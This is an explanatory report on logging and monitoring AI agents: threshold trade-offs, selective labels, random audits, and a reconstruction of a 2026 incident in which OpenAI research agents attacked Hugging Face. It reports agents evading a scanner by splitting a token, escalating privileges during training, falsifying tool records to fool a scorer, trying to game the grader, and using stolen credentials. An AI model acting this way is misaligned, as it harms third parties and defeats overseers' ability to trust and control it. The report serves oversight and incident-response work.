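| **70–79** | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| **60–69 (near misses)** | 18,000 | about 180 | about 100 |
| **Below 60** | 980,000 | 0 to about 1,470 | at least 670 |

Suppose the reviewers are overworked and the company considers raising the threshold to 80. The company can decide this from the stored flags alone. Reviewers would read 1,000 sessions instead of 2,000, precision would rise from 20% to 38%, and the company would miss 20 of the 400 harms it now catches. It can look up those 20 sessions to see whether the harms were serious.

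If the company lowered the threshold to 60 to include the near misses, reviewers would read 20,000 flagged sessions a month, ten times as many as now. They would find about 580 harms, 180 (45%) more than now, and precision would fall from 20% to 2.9%.

That could still be worth the money. If a review costs $5, catching each extra harm costs about $500, or about $270 to $1,000 given the uncertainty in the sample. Most companies would pay that to catch a stolen credential, but probably not to catch an agent overstating how well it tested some code.

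The company can't do this calculation from flags alone. If the system kept every session's score but deleted the text, the company would know that it faced 18,000 more reviews but not that they would uncover 180 harms. If the system deleted the scores too, the company would know neither number.

It could guess from the flagged sessions. Only 2% of those scoring 70 to 79 were harmful, and the rate should be lower in the next band down, so the 18,000 near misses probably include no more than 360 harmful ones. The guess is reasonable just below the threshold if higher scores mean more danger, but it gives only an upper limit, and the true number could be close to zero. It also fails for kinds of harm the monitor barely recognizes, such as deliberately poor work.

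### The missing part of the curve

Researchers usually show this trade-off as a curve that plots recall against the false alarm rate, with one point for each possible threshold. Pramod and colleagues, whose benchmark of agent traces appeared above, draw the curve by applying different thresholds to traces already labeled harmful or benign. They assume that the company can handle only a limited number of false alarms, and they report recall at thresholds that flag less than 10% of benign traces. They can do this because they have every trace, whatever its score.

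The company in the example now flags 0.16% of harmless sessions, so its stored flags cover the curve only from zero to 0.16%. Lowering the threshold to 60 would raise that rate to about 1.9%. At the benchmark's limit of 10%, the company would get about 100,000 false alarms a month, far more than it could review. Its stored flags cover less than a sixtieth of the range up to that limit.

Even for the thresholds its records cover, the company can compare the recall of two thresholds but can't calculate the recall of either. It knows that a threshold of 80 would catch 95% as many harms as a threshold of 70, but not how many harms there are in total. If all the actions scoring below 60 are harmless, lowering the threshold to 60 raises recall from 69% to 100%. If 1,470 of them are harmful, it raises recall from 20% to only 28%.

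Either way, the company catches about 180 more harms by doing 18,000 more reviews, so it can choose a threshold without knowing its recall. A company that can't do the tens of thousands of reviews needed to measure recall precisely might still be able to review the 1,000 near misses needed to estimate this tradeoff.

Rules have the same asymmetry. Engineers can use stored flags to test a proposal to stop flagging deletions in temporary folders, because the change only removes flags. They can't fully test a proposal to flag every session in which an agent opens a password file, because the log includes only those sessions that were flagged for another reason.

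### Selective labels

Lakkaraju and colleagues gave this problem its usual name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In the standard example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and the court learns whether the defendant would come back only if the judge releases them. Nobody can therefore score an algorithm on the defendants it would release but judges jailed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart-attack prediction, treats verification bias as a closely related problem.

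The notation is short. Let *Y\** be the true outcome, 1 for harm and 0 for none, and let *Z* be 1 if somebody found out and 0 if nobody did. The recorded outcome is then

*Y* = *Z* × *Y\**

A recorded zero can mean that no harm occurred or that nobody checked. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that such records generally give only a range for how well an algorithm performs. To get a single value, the paper assumes that whether a case was checked depended only on its recorded facts and chance, and that every kind of case had some probability of being checked.

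Bail records often violate the first assumption, because a judge may notice things in the courtroom that never reach the file. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such hidden information leads to misleading evaluations. A monitor's flags are more likely to satisfy the assumption. If reviewers open every flag, the score alone determines which sessions they read, and the system can store the score.

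But flags violate the second assumption completely, because a session that scores 65 has no chance of review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) finds the same problem with human experts. When experts find a type of case so easy that they always decide it the same way, and that decision hides the outcome, there are no labeled cases of that type to weight.

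Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If defendants are assigned to judges at random, the most lenient judge has released the widest range of people, and the court knows how they all behaved. Researchers take that group and remove the people the algorithm rates riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. They then compare how often the remaining people failed to return with how often the people released by the stricter judge did. The method can't assess an algorithm more lenient than the most lenient judge, because the additional defendants it would release were jailed and nobody knows whether they would have returned.

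A company could make its monitor more suspicious in a random 5% of sessions by lowering the threshold from 70 to 60. Reviewers would then read about 900 near misses a month (sessions scoring from 60 up to 70), instead of the 18,000 they would read if the threshold were lowered for every session, and find about nine harms. After four months they would have found around 36, enough to estimate that all near misses together include roughly 125 to 250 harms a month. This works even under flag-only logging because the monitor flags all the extra sessions. It's probably the cheapest fix for a company that refuses to store anything else, but it gives no information about sessions that score below 60.

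### Retraining a monitor on its own flags

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the old one. This gets worse if engineers also train the new system on those data.

Suppose 390 of the company's 400 caught harms involve deleted files or leaked passwords and only 10 involve deliberately poor work, while most of the harms the monitor missed are poor work. Engineers retrain the monitor on the 2,000 reviewed flags. These include many deletions, which the new version learns to recognize with fewer false alarms, but few examples of poor work. Next month it flags 1,000 sessions, of which 384 involve deletions or leaks and 4 involve poor work. Precision has risen from 20% to 39%, so the monitor appears to have improved, but the next round of training will start with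 4 examples of poor work instead of 10.

Storing every trace doesn't prevent this by itself. Engineers who need harmless examples may label all 998,000 sessions that the monitor passed as harmless. Most of them are, but the rest include the harms the monitor missed, so the engineers would train the new monitor to miss them too. This is arguably worse than training on flags alone, which would leave those sessions out.

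*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tests a single round of such training in simulations of a child-abuse hotline. The outcome of a call is known only if a worker decides to investigate it, so the hotline closely resembles a monitor that stores only flags. The researchers trained models on labels from the investigated calls, then tested them on all calls using the true answers from the simulation. Every method that learned from outcomes did worse than it did with complete labels. The simulations don't show how quickly a monitor would get worse over repeated rounds.

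### Blocked actions

Some monitors stop an action before it takes effect. Even full-trace logging can then record only the attempt, because the action has no result.

Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder called "old_results" and the monitor blocks it. A reviewer has to decide whether the block was correct, but the user may have had a second copy or wanted the folder gone. If the deletion had gone ahead, the user's complaint or silence would have been some evidence. Because it was blocked, the reviewer has to predict what would have happened, so a blocking monitor's measured precision is partly a matter of opinion. Its false alarms are also easy to overlook, because users may put up with them.

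Blocking an action also changes the rest of the session. The agent may give up, ask for permission or look for a way around the block, as OpenAI's model did when it split up a token that a scanner had blocked. Reviewers therefore can't tell from the later steps what the agent would have done without the block.

Engineers can partly recover the missing outcome of a blocked action. If the system saves the state of the workspace when it blocks a command, they can run the command in an isolated copy and see what it destroys. This works well for files but badly for an email to a customer, whose reaction nobody can simulate. Engineers can also run a new blocking rule for a few weeks without enforcing it and record which actions it would have stopped. Where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, the company could let a small random share of blocked actions through to see what happens. It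 would be reckless to do this with actions that might leak credentials or damage somebody else's systems.

### Testing a new rule on stored traces

With full traces, engineers can find out what a new rule would have done last month before they let it loose on next month's sessions:

1. They write the rule using traces from some weeks and set aside traces from other weeks without looking at them.
2. They run the old monitor and the new rule over the set-aside traces and pick out the sessions on which the two disagree.
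3. Reviewers read a random sample of the sessions that only the new rule flags and, if it is meant to replace the old one, of those that only the old monitor flags. They aren't told which is which.
4. The engineers scale the results up to a full month and compare the extra harms with the extra reviews.

Suppose a rule about password files would flag 5,000 sessions a month that the current monitor passes. Reviewers read 500 of them and find 15 harms, so the rule would catch about 150 more harms a month, or roughly 80 to 250 allowing for chance. Finding each harm this way takes about 33 reviews, compared with about 100 if the threshold is lowered instead, so the rule is the better use of the reviewers' time.

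The first step matters because a rule will look good on the incident that inspired it. The test also requires traces that contain the data the rule checks. If the system stored tool calls but discarded their results, nobody can test a rule that looks for passwords in the results.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has tried similar tests on the models that help it decide which tax returns to audit. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the agency's inspector general, says that the IRS checked models against past audit results only before putting them into use. Afterwards, it had no adequate process for telling whether they did better than the old methods. Results from audits selected by an earlier method also can't show what a new model would find among the returns that method passed over.

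When the monitor can interrupt the agent, replaying an old trace shows when the monitor would first have raised the alarm, but not what would have happened next, because the rest of the trace was recorded without an alarm. OpenAI says its current monitor of the agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. That may well be right, but a page helps only if somebody acts on it. After an alert in June, on-call staff had advised that there was no need to stop the test.

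In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also ran its "auto-review" model, which checks risky tool calls before they run, on traces from the incident. It found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each trace tested. In the report, OpenAI doesn't say how many harmless actions the model would flag in ordinary research runs. That number matters because, under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of being paged.

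### Searching old traces for a pattern learned later

When engineers discover a new kind of harm, they will want to search earlier sessions to learn how long it has been going on. If only flagged actions were logged, they would find only the cases that the monitor had flagged for some other reason.

After the July incident, OpenAI carried out such a search. According to its technical report, it reviewed the models' reasoning, actions and final outputs in millions of rollouts. A rollout is one attempt by a model at a task in training or testing, so it corresponds to a session. Until then, OpenAI had focused this sort of monitoring on its internal coding agents, not on research runs. If it had stored research traces only when a monitor flagged them, it would have had little to search.

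One question was whether the model behind the incident had picked up its habits in training. OpenAI found that unauthorized probing of infrastructure became more common during one training run that contributed to that model. In one case, the agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent explored its surroundings and discovered that its browser had administrator privileges. It used them to take control of the machine and change the time, and the training process rewarded it for succeeding.

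The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed fairly flat during the training run, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Counting only the total would have missed this increase.

These findings depend on ordinary traces as well as bad ones, because a rate is calculated over both. To see whether the rate changed, reviewers have to judge early and late sessions by the same standard. A count of old flags might have risen only because somebody improved the monitor halfway through.

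The report leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge the precision of these results. OpenAI says that hindsight improved its recall for the kinds of behavior seen in the incident, but gives no figures for recall or false positives. Software presumably did most of the judging, since people can't read millions of traces, and OpenAI doesn't say whether people checked a random sample of the verdicts.

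The direction of a trend is easier to trust than its level. If the reviewing software wrongly marks the same share of harmless sessions throughout, the measured rate will be too high at the start and at the end, but a real rise will still show up. The trend can mislead if the error rates change during training. For example, a model whose reasoning gradually became more explicit would be easier to catch, so the measured rate could rise even if its behavior stayed the same. Checking a few hundred verdicts each from early and late in the run would help show whether the error rates changed.

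### Reserving some reviews for random cases

The IRS has long reserved some of its audits for tax returns that nobody suspects. Its ordinary audits target returns that look wrong, but its National Research Program audits a random sample, with different sampling rates for different groups of taxpayers, and examines those returns almost line by line.

The IRS uses the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to refit the Discriminant Function (DIF) score, which helps decide who gets an ordinary audit. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) point out in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* that the results of ordinary audits don't go into the DIF score. This protects the score from the loop described above. If some form of cheating gets a low score today, a random audit can still find it, and the next version of the score can take it into account.

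Some newer IRS models are trained on current tax returns without audit results, and TIGTA advises the agency to refine them with those results. It suggests that the models stop recommending an issue that auditors keep finding unproductive, which resembles raising a threshold and requires only ordinary audits. It also suggests studying problems that auditors found but the model hadn't suggested. For agents, the equivalent is to have reviewers read the whole flagged session, not just the flagged action. This is useful, but it doesn't uncover problems in returns or sessions that nobody selected.

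Random audits are expensive, and the IRS has cut them back heavily. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, the annual sample fell from about 45,000 returns for tax year 2001 to 14,200 for 2015 and 4,000 for 2021. The IRS drew only 1,500 of those 4,000 from all returns, and chose the other 2,500 from returns more likely to owe a lot of extra tax. Smaller samples are most limiting when the agency wants to study one group. The program used to include more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed a tax credit for low earners, and now includes fewer than 500.

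The results also arrive late. The estimate for 2014 to 2016 came out in October 2022. Holtzblatt (2026) told Congress in *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026* that it would have no reliable data on compliance with the new deductions for tips and overtime before they expire at the end of 2028. A company reviewing agent sessions should get its results in days or weeks, as long as it doesn't put off reviewing the random cases until the flagged ones are done.

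Random selection also can't make up for what auditors fail to notice. Auditors detected $145 billion a year in tax that individuals had underreported. The IRS raises that to $278 billion with a statistical adjustment for what the auditors missed. In a pilot, two groups of IRS examiners looked at the same returns from very rich taxpayers and generally identified different problems, according to GAO.

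#### Trading revenue against measurement

Henderson and colleagues asked whether the IRS could use one set of audits both to collect money and to estimate how much tax people underreport. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population, so they knew what an audit of every return would find. Each year, a program chose 600 returns from more than 10,000. It received the results a year later and used them to improve its next choices. The researchers repeated the simulation 20 times for each method.

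The greedy method always picked the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. A second method chose 10% of its audits at random and the rest greedily. The researchers' method, adaptive bin sampling, grouped returns by predicted risk and sampled the riskier groups more heavily, but gave every return some chance of being audited. It then weighted the results as Pinterest does.

| Method | Tax recovered over nine years | Bias of the estimate | Spread between runs | Audits that changed nothing |
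|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All random** | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| **Greedy** | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| **Greedy, 10% random** | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| **Bin sampling, favoring revenue** | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| **Bin sampling, favoring the estimate** | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

The greedy method recovered the most money, although its lead over the other targeted methods was within the margin of error. This is some evidence against the more pessimistic predictions about retraining, because a program that learned mostly from its own choices kept finding underpayments. Henderson and colleagues suggest that it explored by accident because its predictions were noisy and the pool of returns changed every year, but they caution that this might not be enough in a larger population. Its estimate of total underpayment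 was off by 16%, and no one could have discovered the error from its own audits.

Bin sampling almost eliminated the bias and gave up only about 5% to 7% of the revenue. But its estimates varied so much that the typical error of a single run, combining bias and spread, was about 31% for the version of bin sampling that favors revenue, compared with 19% for the greedy method and 10% for the greedy method with some random audits. Henderson and colleagues still prefer bin sampling because public agencies often need estimates that are right on average, which the greedy methods can't guarantee. Averaging estimates over several years also reduces random noise but not bias.

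A private company has no such duty, but it still has reason to be cautious about the 10% option. That method's low error comes from using a model to predict the results for returns that nobody audited. Doing the same for agents would mean trusting the monitor's scores for sessions that nobody read, when the company is trying to check those scores.

The bigger difference is that harms are much rarer than unpaid tax. Nearly half of the random audits in the simulation found at least $200 in unpaid tax, so 600 of them yielded hundreds of useful examples. If the company read 600 random unflagged sessions, it would expect to find at most one harm, and quite possibly none. Reading 600 near misses would turn up about six harms. If the aim is to find examples for retraining, most of the reserved reviews should therefore go to near misses. Some still have to go to low-scoring sessions, because a kind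 of harm that the monitor doesn't detect at all may never come near the threshold.

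## Reconstructing an incident that took many steps

Reviewing more sessions uncovers more harms, but someone then has to work out how each one happened, which is hardest when the agent took many steps to cause it.

Suppose an incident takes six steps, and the monitor flags each step with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that it flags at least one is

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%

The chance that it flags all six, so that a flag-only log holds the whole incident, is

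0.3⁶ ≈ 0.07%

On average the log will hold 1.8 of the six steps, and in 63% of such incidents it will hold one or two. The company would usually learn that something had happened but almost never have a record of all six steps. The monitor would have to flag each step with probability 0.89 to give an even chance of a complete record.

In practice, the steps of an incident aren't independent, because some agents act more conspicuously than others. Suppose the monitor flags each step with probability 0.5 in half of all incidents and 0.1 in the other half, which keeps the average at 0.3. The chance of at least one flag falls to 73%, and the chance of a complete record rises to 0.8%. At the extreme, where the monitor flags either every step or none, both chances are 30%. So when flags cluster, the company overlooks more incidents but has more complete records of those it notices.

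Dependence can instead make complete records even rarer if blocking one step leads an agent to disguise the next, as happened with the OpenAI model that split up its token.

The chance of a complete record can't exceed the chance that the monitor flags the least suspicious step, however the steps depend on one another. If one of the six steps is opening a public web page, and the monitor flags that 1% of the time, then at most 1% of incidents leave a complete record. This limit matters a lot because many steps that lead to harm are harmless on their own.

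A company is more likely to get a complete record if it stores the whole session whenever the monitor flags any part of it. If all six steps happen in one session, the chance of a complete record is 88%, the same as the chance of a flag. But if the steps happen in six different sessions, the monitor has to flag every one, and the chance of a complete record is again 0.07%. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 spanned hundreds of sessions.

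### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a secret string as proof. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. But they all installed software from the same internal package store, called Artifactory. On July 8, some agents discovered that they could leave messages there by creating folders and using the messages as folder names. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

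These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. OpenAI set the dates they could cover, supplied the data and could redact their report. They write that, apart from the redactions they disclose, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

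One line of events in their account has six steps (times are in UTC):

1. At about 08:00 on July 9, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked on the board for credentials.
2. At about 09:40 on July 10, an agent called 38148c found working credentials exposed on the internet and posted them.
3. At about 04:40 on July 11, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose files.
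4. Another agent reproduced the attack and posted its version.
5. An agent called MARB051 saw this, dropped its own project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organize the work.
6. At about 16:00, an agent called JAN183411 got a Hugging Face server to run its code.

A monitor would have good reason to flag the malicious upload and the code execution, but a question to other agents or a change of project is much less alarming. If the log omitted steps like these, an investigator would struggle to explain why hundreds of agents targeted Hugging Face on the same day. Even with those steps recorded, Wijk and colleagues couldn't confirm that 38148c got the job of finding credentials from MARB051, though they think it probably did.

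### Measuring how much of the incident was missing

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 traces, which it calls transcripts, and then about 200 more. Its staff found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents used. All of the roughly 285 traces were complete or nearly complete and included the model's reasoning. The investigators didn't know how many other agents had taken part.

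To find out, they needed a record that OpenAI's search hadn't affected, and the message board was one. OpenAI had copied about 1.2 million entries from it. Most were fragments of files, but about 63,000 were separate messages. If the set of traces was nearly complete, it should contain the author of nearly any message picked at random.

The investigators drew 100 random messages and had an AI model search the traces for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the search found the agent that wrote the message in three cases. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found it in six. OpenAI then drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and found the agent for 25% of those. Such searches miss some matches, so the true share was probably a little higher, and OpenAI estimated it at roughly 30%.

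The larger sample was necessary because finding three authors out of 15 is compatible with coverage from 4% to 48%, whereas 25% of 300 has a margin of about five points either way. The increase from three to six on the same 15 messages also shows how much the result depended on who searched, as with the reviewers who overlook harmful sessions.

For the investigators' last visit, OpenAI ran a much simpler search. It pulled every ExploitGym trace from July 7 to 13, from either of the two models involved, that mentioned the board's location together with the two letters agents put at the start of their messages. This produced 1,196 traces, some of which the investigators already had, and brought the total to about 1,300. They repeated the test with 100 random messages:

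| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| **Found the agent and the action that wrote the message** | 93 |
| **Found the likely agent but not the action** | 6 |
| **Found neither** | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in the larger set wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the traces contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. The second number is lower because many traces are missing some of their agent's actions. Both estimates are reasonable, though finding 99 authors out of 100 can't by itself rule out a true share of 95%.

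The test also measures only activity that involved the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would have left no message to sample, and the simpler search would have missed its trace too. Agents communicated in other places, including through shared files on outside services, but the investigators' scans suggest that these places carried a small minority of the traffic.

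OpenAI's staff picked whole traces out of an archive after the event, when they knew what to look for, rather than logging only what a monitor flagged. The 25% to 30% therefore doesn't estimate what a monitor would have saved at the time, which could have been more or less. It also counts messages, not steps of the attack. But like a company that has only flagged sessions, the investigators couldn't tell from their traces how much was missing. They could fill the gap only because OpenAI had kept the rest.

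### What the wider set changed

With the smaller set, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, was a phase in some large project. With the larger set, they discovered that it was an agent's name, usually referring to a successor to PHASEONE10841 with the same task and a much larger budget. This agent had taken over its predecessor's notes and organized hundreds of other agents. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 traces drawn at random, nine belonged to agents that had received work passed down from it.

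They had also been unsure whether each name on the board belonged to a single agent. Once they could trace almost any message to its author, they found that each name usually did belong to one agent, so they could follow individual agents from day to day and sort the messages into projects. They still couldn't say how sophisticated the coordination was after their second visit, but after the third they could describe several large projects, most of them attempts to fool the program that scored the tasks, and show that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects.

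The traces also suggested a different motive. Hugging Face had inferred that the attacker wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Many agents already had a way to produce the secret string, but expected the scorer to read their traces and reject an answer they hadn't obtained through the specified weakness. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

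The evidence about motive is suggestive but not conclusive. An AI model read the traces of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, so most were interested in both. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. If the labels are right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

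### The gaps that remained

#### Missing times

Each trace came with approximate start and end times, but no times for the actions in between. OpenAI said it couldn't recover the missing times within the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for places where the time appeared in a trace, for example because an agent had checked the date on its computer, and estimated the other times from those.

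The investigators tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the neighboring ones. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered the easy parts of the traces. One action counted as falsified seemed to predate the message board. The investigators suspect that its timing or order is wrong, or that it wasn't falsified.

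The estimated times for the main events look accurate. They put the discovery of the credentials at about 09:40 on July 10, and OpenAI gives 09:41. The investigators could see the companies' published timelines, so this is not a fully independent check. The two accounts also disagree on a detail, since OpenAI counts 14 valid credentials and Wijk and colleagues mention two.

#### Lost activity

Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment on a larger machine. Some containers reset themselves, which erased the agent's recent actions from its trace and its memory, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent noted in its reasoning that it saw messages it had written but didn't remember sending. The investigators estimate that resets erased about 3% to 4% of what agents did after finding the board.

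Some traces also stop too early. Three of the 100 sampled messages appeared 30 minutes to three and a half hours after their likely author's trace ended. At about 01:30 on July 12, many agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators think some outside process probably killed them, but they don't know which or why.

#### The earlier message board

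Since May, agents had used Artifactory to leave each other messages. Their traffic overloaded it on July 4, and on July 6 OpenAI switched to a fresh installation. OpenAI told the outside investigators that the switch erased the earlier messages, but wrote in its own report that it preserved the old installation's storage. Both statements could be true if the new system started empty and the old disks still exist. The investigators saw none of the earlier messages and only one trace from before the switch.

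This gap limits what the outside investigators could verify about how the agents learned to do this. According to OpenAI, the research model behind most of the attack was trained while the earlier board existed. OpenAI's staff later studied that training, but the investigators could not check the staff's findings against the earlier board.

#### Falsified entries

At least 96 traces, about 7% of the set, contain tool calls the agents falsified, so the record doesn't match what happened on the machine. The agents' reasoning suggests they wanted to deceive the scorer, not people. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. But their search missed some cases they already knew of, so the true share is probably higher, and they may have missed more ambitious falsifications.

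OpenAI says that no attempt it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the traces OpenAI gave them. Perhaps OpenAI's monitors read a separate log. If so, comparing that log with the traces would show which entries are false, but neither report describes such a comparison.

#### AI models as readers

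Many traces ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far too much for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, using free credits from OpenAI, and checked what they could by hand. Sol made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

About 5% of the agents in the incident were themselves running on Sol. The investigators saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Having a different company's model read a sample of the same traces would have been a useful check.

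### How the two companies matched their records

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from the victim's side. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into the company's servers, but the company didn't know which model was responsible. It first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attacker's commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

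Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. It covers about 17,600 actions from July 9 to July 13, which the company grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Most of this evidence came from the attacking agents. They had taken over an outside computing environment rented by another company's customer and used it as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it while fighting off the attack. According to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face then correlated the logged actions with records from its own servers.

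The 17,600 actions are only those Hugging Face could recover, and nobody has published an estimate of how many are missing. The logs contained commands but not the full reasoning and messages that OpenAI had. Hugging Face wrote about "the agent", while OpenAI's traces show about 700 agents. But Hugging Face had records from its own servers, which OpenAI lacked, and could see what the commands did there.

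For several days, neither company knew that both were dealing with the same incident. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, an alert led OpenAI to investigate suspicious activity on its own systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials.

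Hugging Face had already canceled two of them in its own response to the attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), this was when OpenAI realized the two incidents were one. OpenAI reports two more matches, its Artifactory server's address and the same storage account, which both appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

So the companies connected their records by matching the exact credentials, server address and account name. If either had stored only a summary such as "agent used a stolen credential", the match would have been much harder. Companies have good reason not to keep live passwords in their logs, but they can store a *hash* instead, a fixed-length code computed from the password. If a credential is long and random, two companies that use the same hashing method can compare hashes without revealing it.

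The agents also left evidence in public. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, published in September by researchers from several organizations, is a third reconstruction and uses only public information. It reports that agents ignored a warning from Hugging Face and tried to remove traces of their work. Outsiders will rarely be able to reconstruct an incident this way, because most incidents inside a company leave nothing on the public internet.

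### Tracing causes backward and effects forward

*Backtracking Intrusions* (King and Chen, 2003) introduced a security tool for reconstructing incidents. It starts from a suspicious file or program and finds the earlier events that could have affected it. The result is a *provenance graph*, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. If one program writes a file and another reads it, one arrow runs from the first program to the file and a second runs from the file to the program that read it.

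For agents, the items in the graph can be sessions, messages, files and credentials. Take the moment when Hugging Face's server disclosed its files. To trace the cause, an investigator follows the arrows backward:

server discloses files ← malicious dataset ← agent 38148c ← request for credentials ← PHASEONE10841

The investigators think the request is probably connected to 38148c, possibly through another agent, so a good graph would mark the arrow from the request to 38148c as uncertain.

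The investigator finds the damage by following arrows forward. Soon after the disclosure, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on the board. An arrow goes from that message to every agent that read it and used a credential, and from each of those agents to every system it then entered. Following these arrows produces the list of systems to check and credentials to cancel.

Investigators need accurate times to work out which agents could have influenced which. An agent that last read the board at 10:00 cannot have learned anything from a message posted at 10:05. If the times in a trace may be wrong by an hour, an investigator can't tell whether one agent copied another or had the same idea first. The investigators had this problem with the falsified tool calls. At least three agents seem to have succeeded in falsifying one before the agent whose method spread, but the recorded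 times may be wrong.

When an investigator traces an incident backward, one missing record can cut off every step before it, so a log that holds most of the activity can still be too incomplete to reconstruct a long chain. Suppose the investigator starts from the last of six steps. If the log keeps each record with probability 0.9, the chance of getting back to the first step is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and the investigator recovers 3.7 of the five earlier steps on average. If the probability is 0.3, the chance falls to 0.2% and the average to 0.4 steps.

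An investigator can sometimes work around the gap. If several agents copied the same message, the investigator can read it in any one of their traces. An investigator can also infer a link from context, as the AI model did to identify who probably wrote six messages whose exact actions were missing. But an inferred link is weaker evidence than a recorded one, and a chain of several inferred links amounts to guesswork.

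A graph can also have too many arrows. If it has an arrow for every earlier message that might have influenced an agent that opened the message board, almost everything becomes a possible cause of everything else. Security researchers call this *dependency explosion*. Wijk and colleagues dealt with it by having a model go through each stretch of a trace and pick out up to five important messages that the agent wrote and up to ten that it read. A message counted as read only if the agent did something with it.

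Matching the readers to the writers gave them a database of about 110,000 messages with their context. That is more than the agents sent, partly because it includes duplicates and failed attempts to post. The database was good for studying who influenced whom, but they couldn't use it to find missing traces, because it was built from the traces they had. To find those, they still needed the random sample from the board.

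### What each record needs

#### Identifiers

An investigator has to know which session performed an action and which session, if any, assigned the work. The system should assign the session identifiers, because the names agents choose are unreliable. On July 13, one agent posted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered something on the other's behalf. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 of them had posted 429 signed messages. However, at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

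A parent identifier records which session started another, but only when the software registers the link. OpenAI's models have an official tool for delegating work to other agents, but in July they delegated through folder names. A parent field would have been empty or pointed only to the test that launched them. Recovering these informal assignments requires the text that each agent read.

#### Inputs, results and times

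The log should keep the full inputs and tool results. An agent receives another agent's message as the result of a tool call, such as a request to list the folders in Artifactory. If the log keeps the request but drops the result, the agent that received the message will seem to have decided by itself to attack Hugging Face.

Each action needs its own timestamp from a clock the agent doesn't control. A sequence number is also useful. If a trace jumps from action 412 to action 460, an investigator knows that 47 actions are missing. Sequence numbers would have made the losses from container resets much easier to measure.

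#### Versions and settings

Hugging Face could not identify the model that attacked it, but OpenAI could. Identifying the model mattered because about 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and only about 5% on Sol. The log should record the exact model version, because later training can change how a model behaves.

It should do the same for the monitor, and record whether the monitor was on. OpenAI had turned off its cybersecurity classifiers for these tests, so an investigator could not infer anything from the absence of flags.

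#### Approvals and interventions

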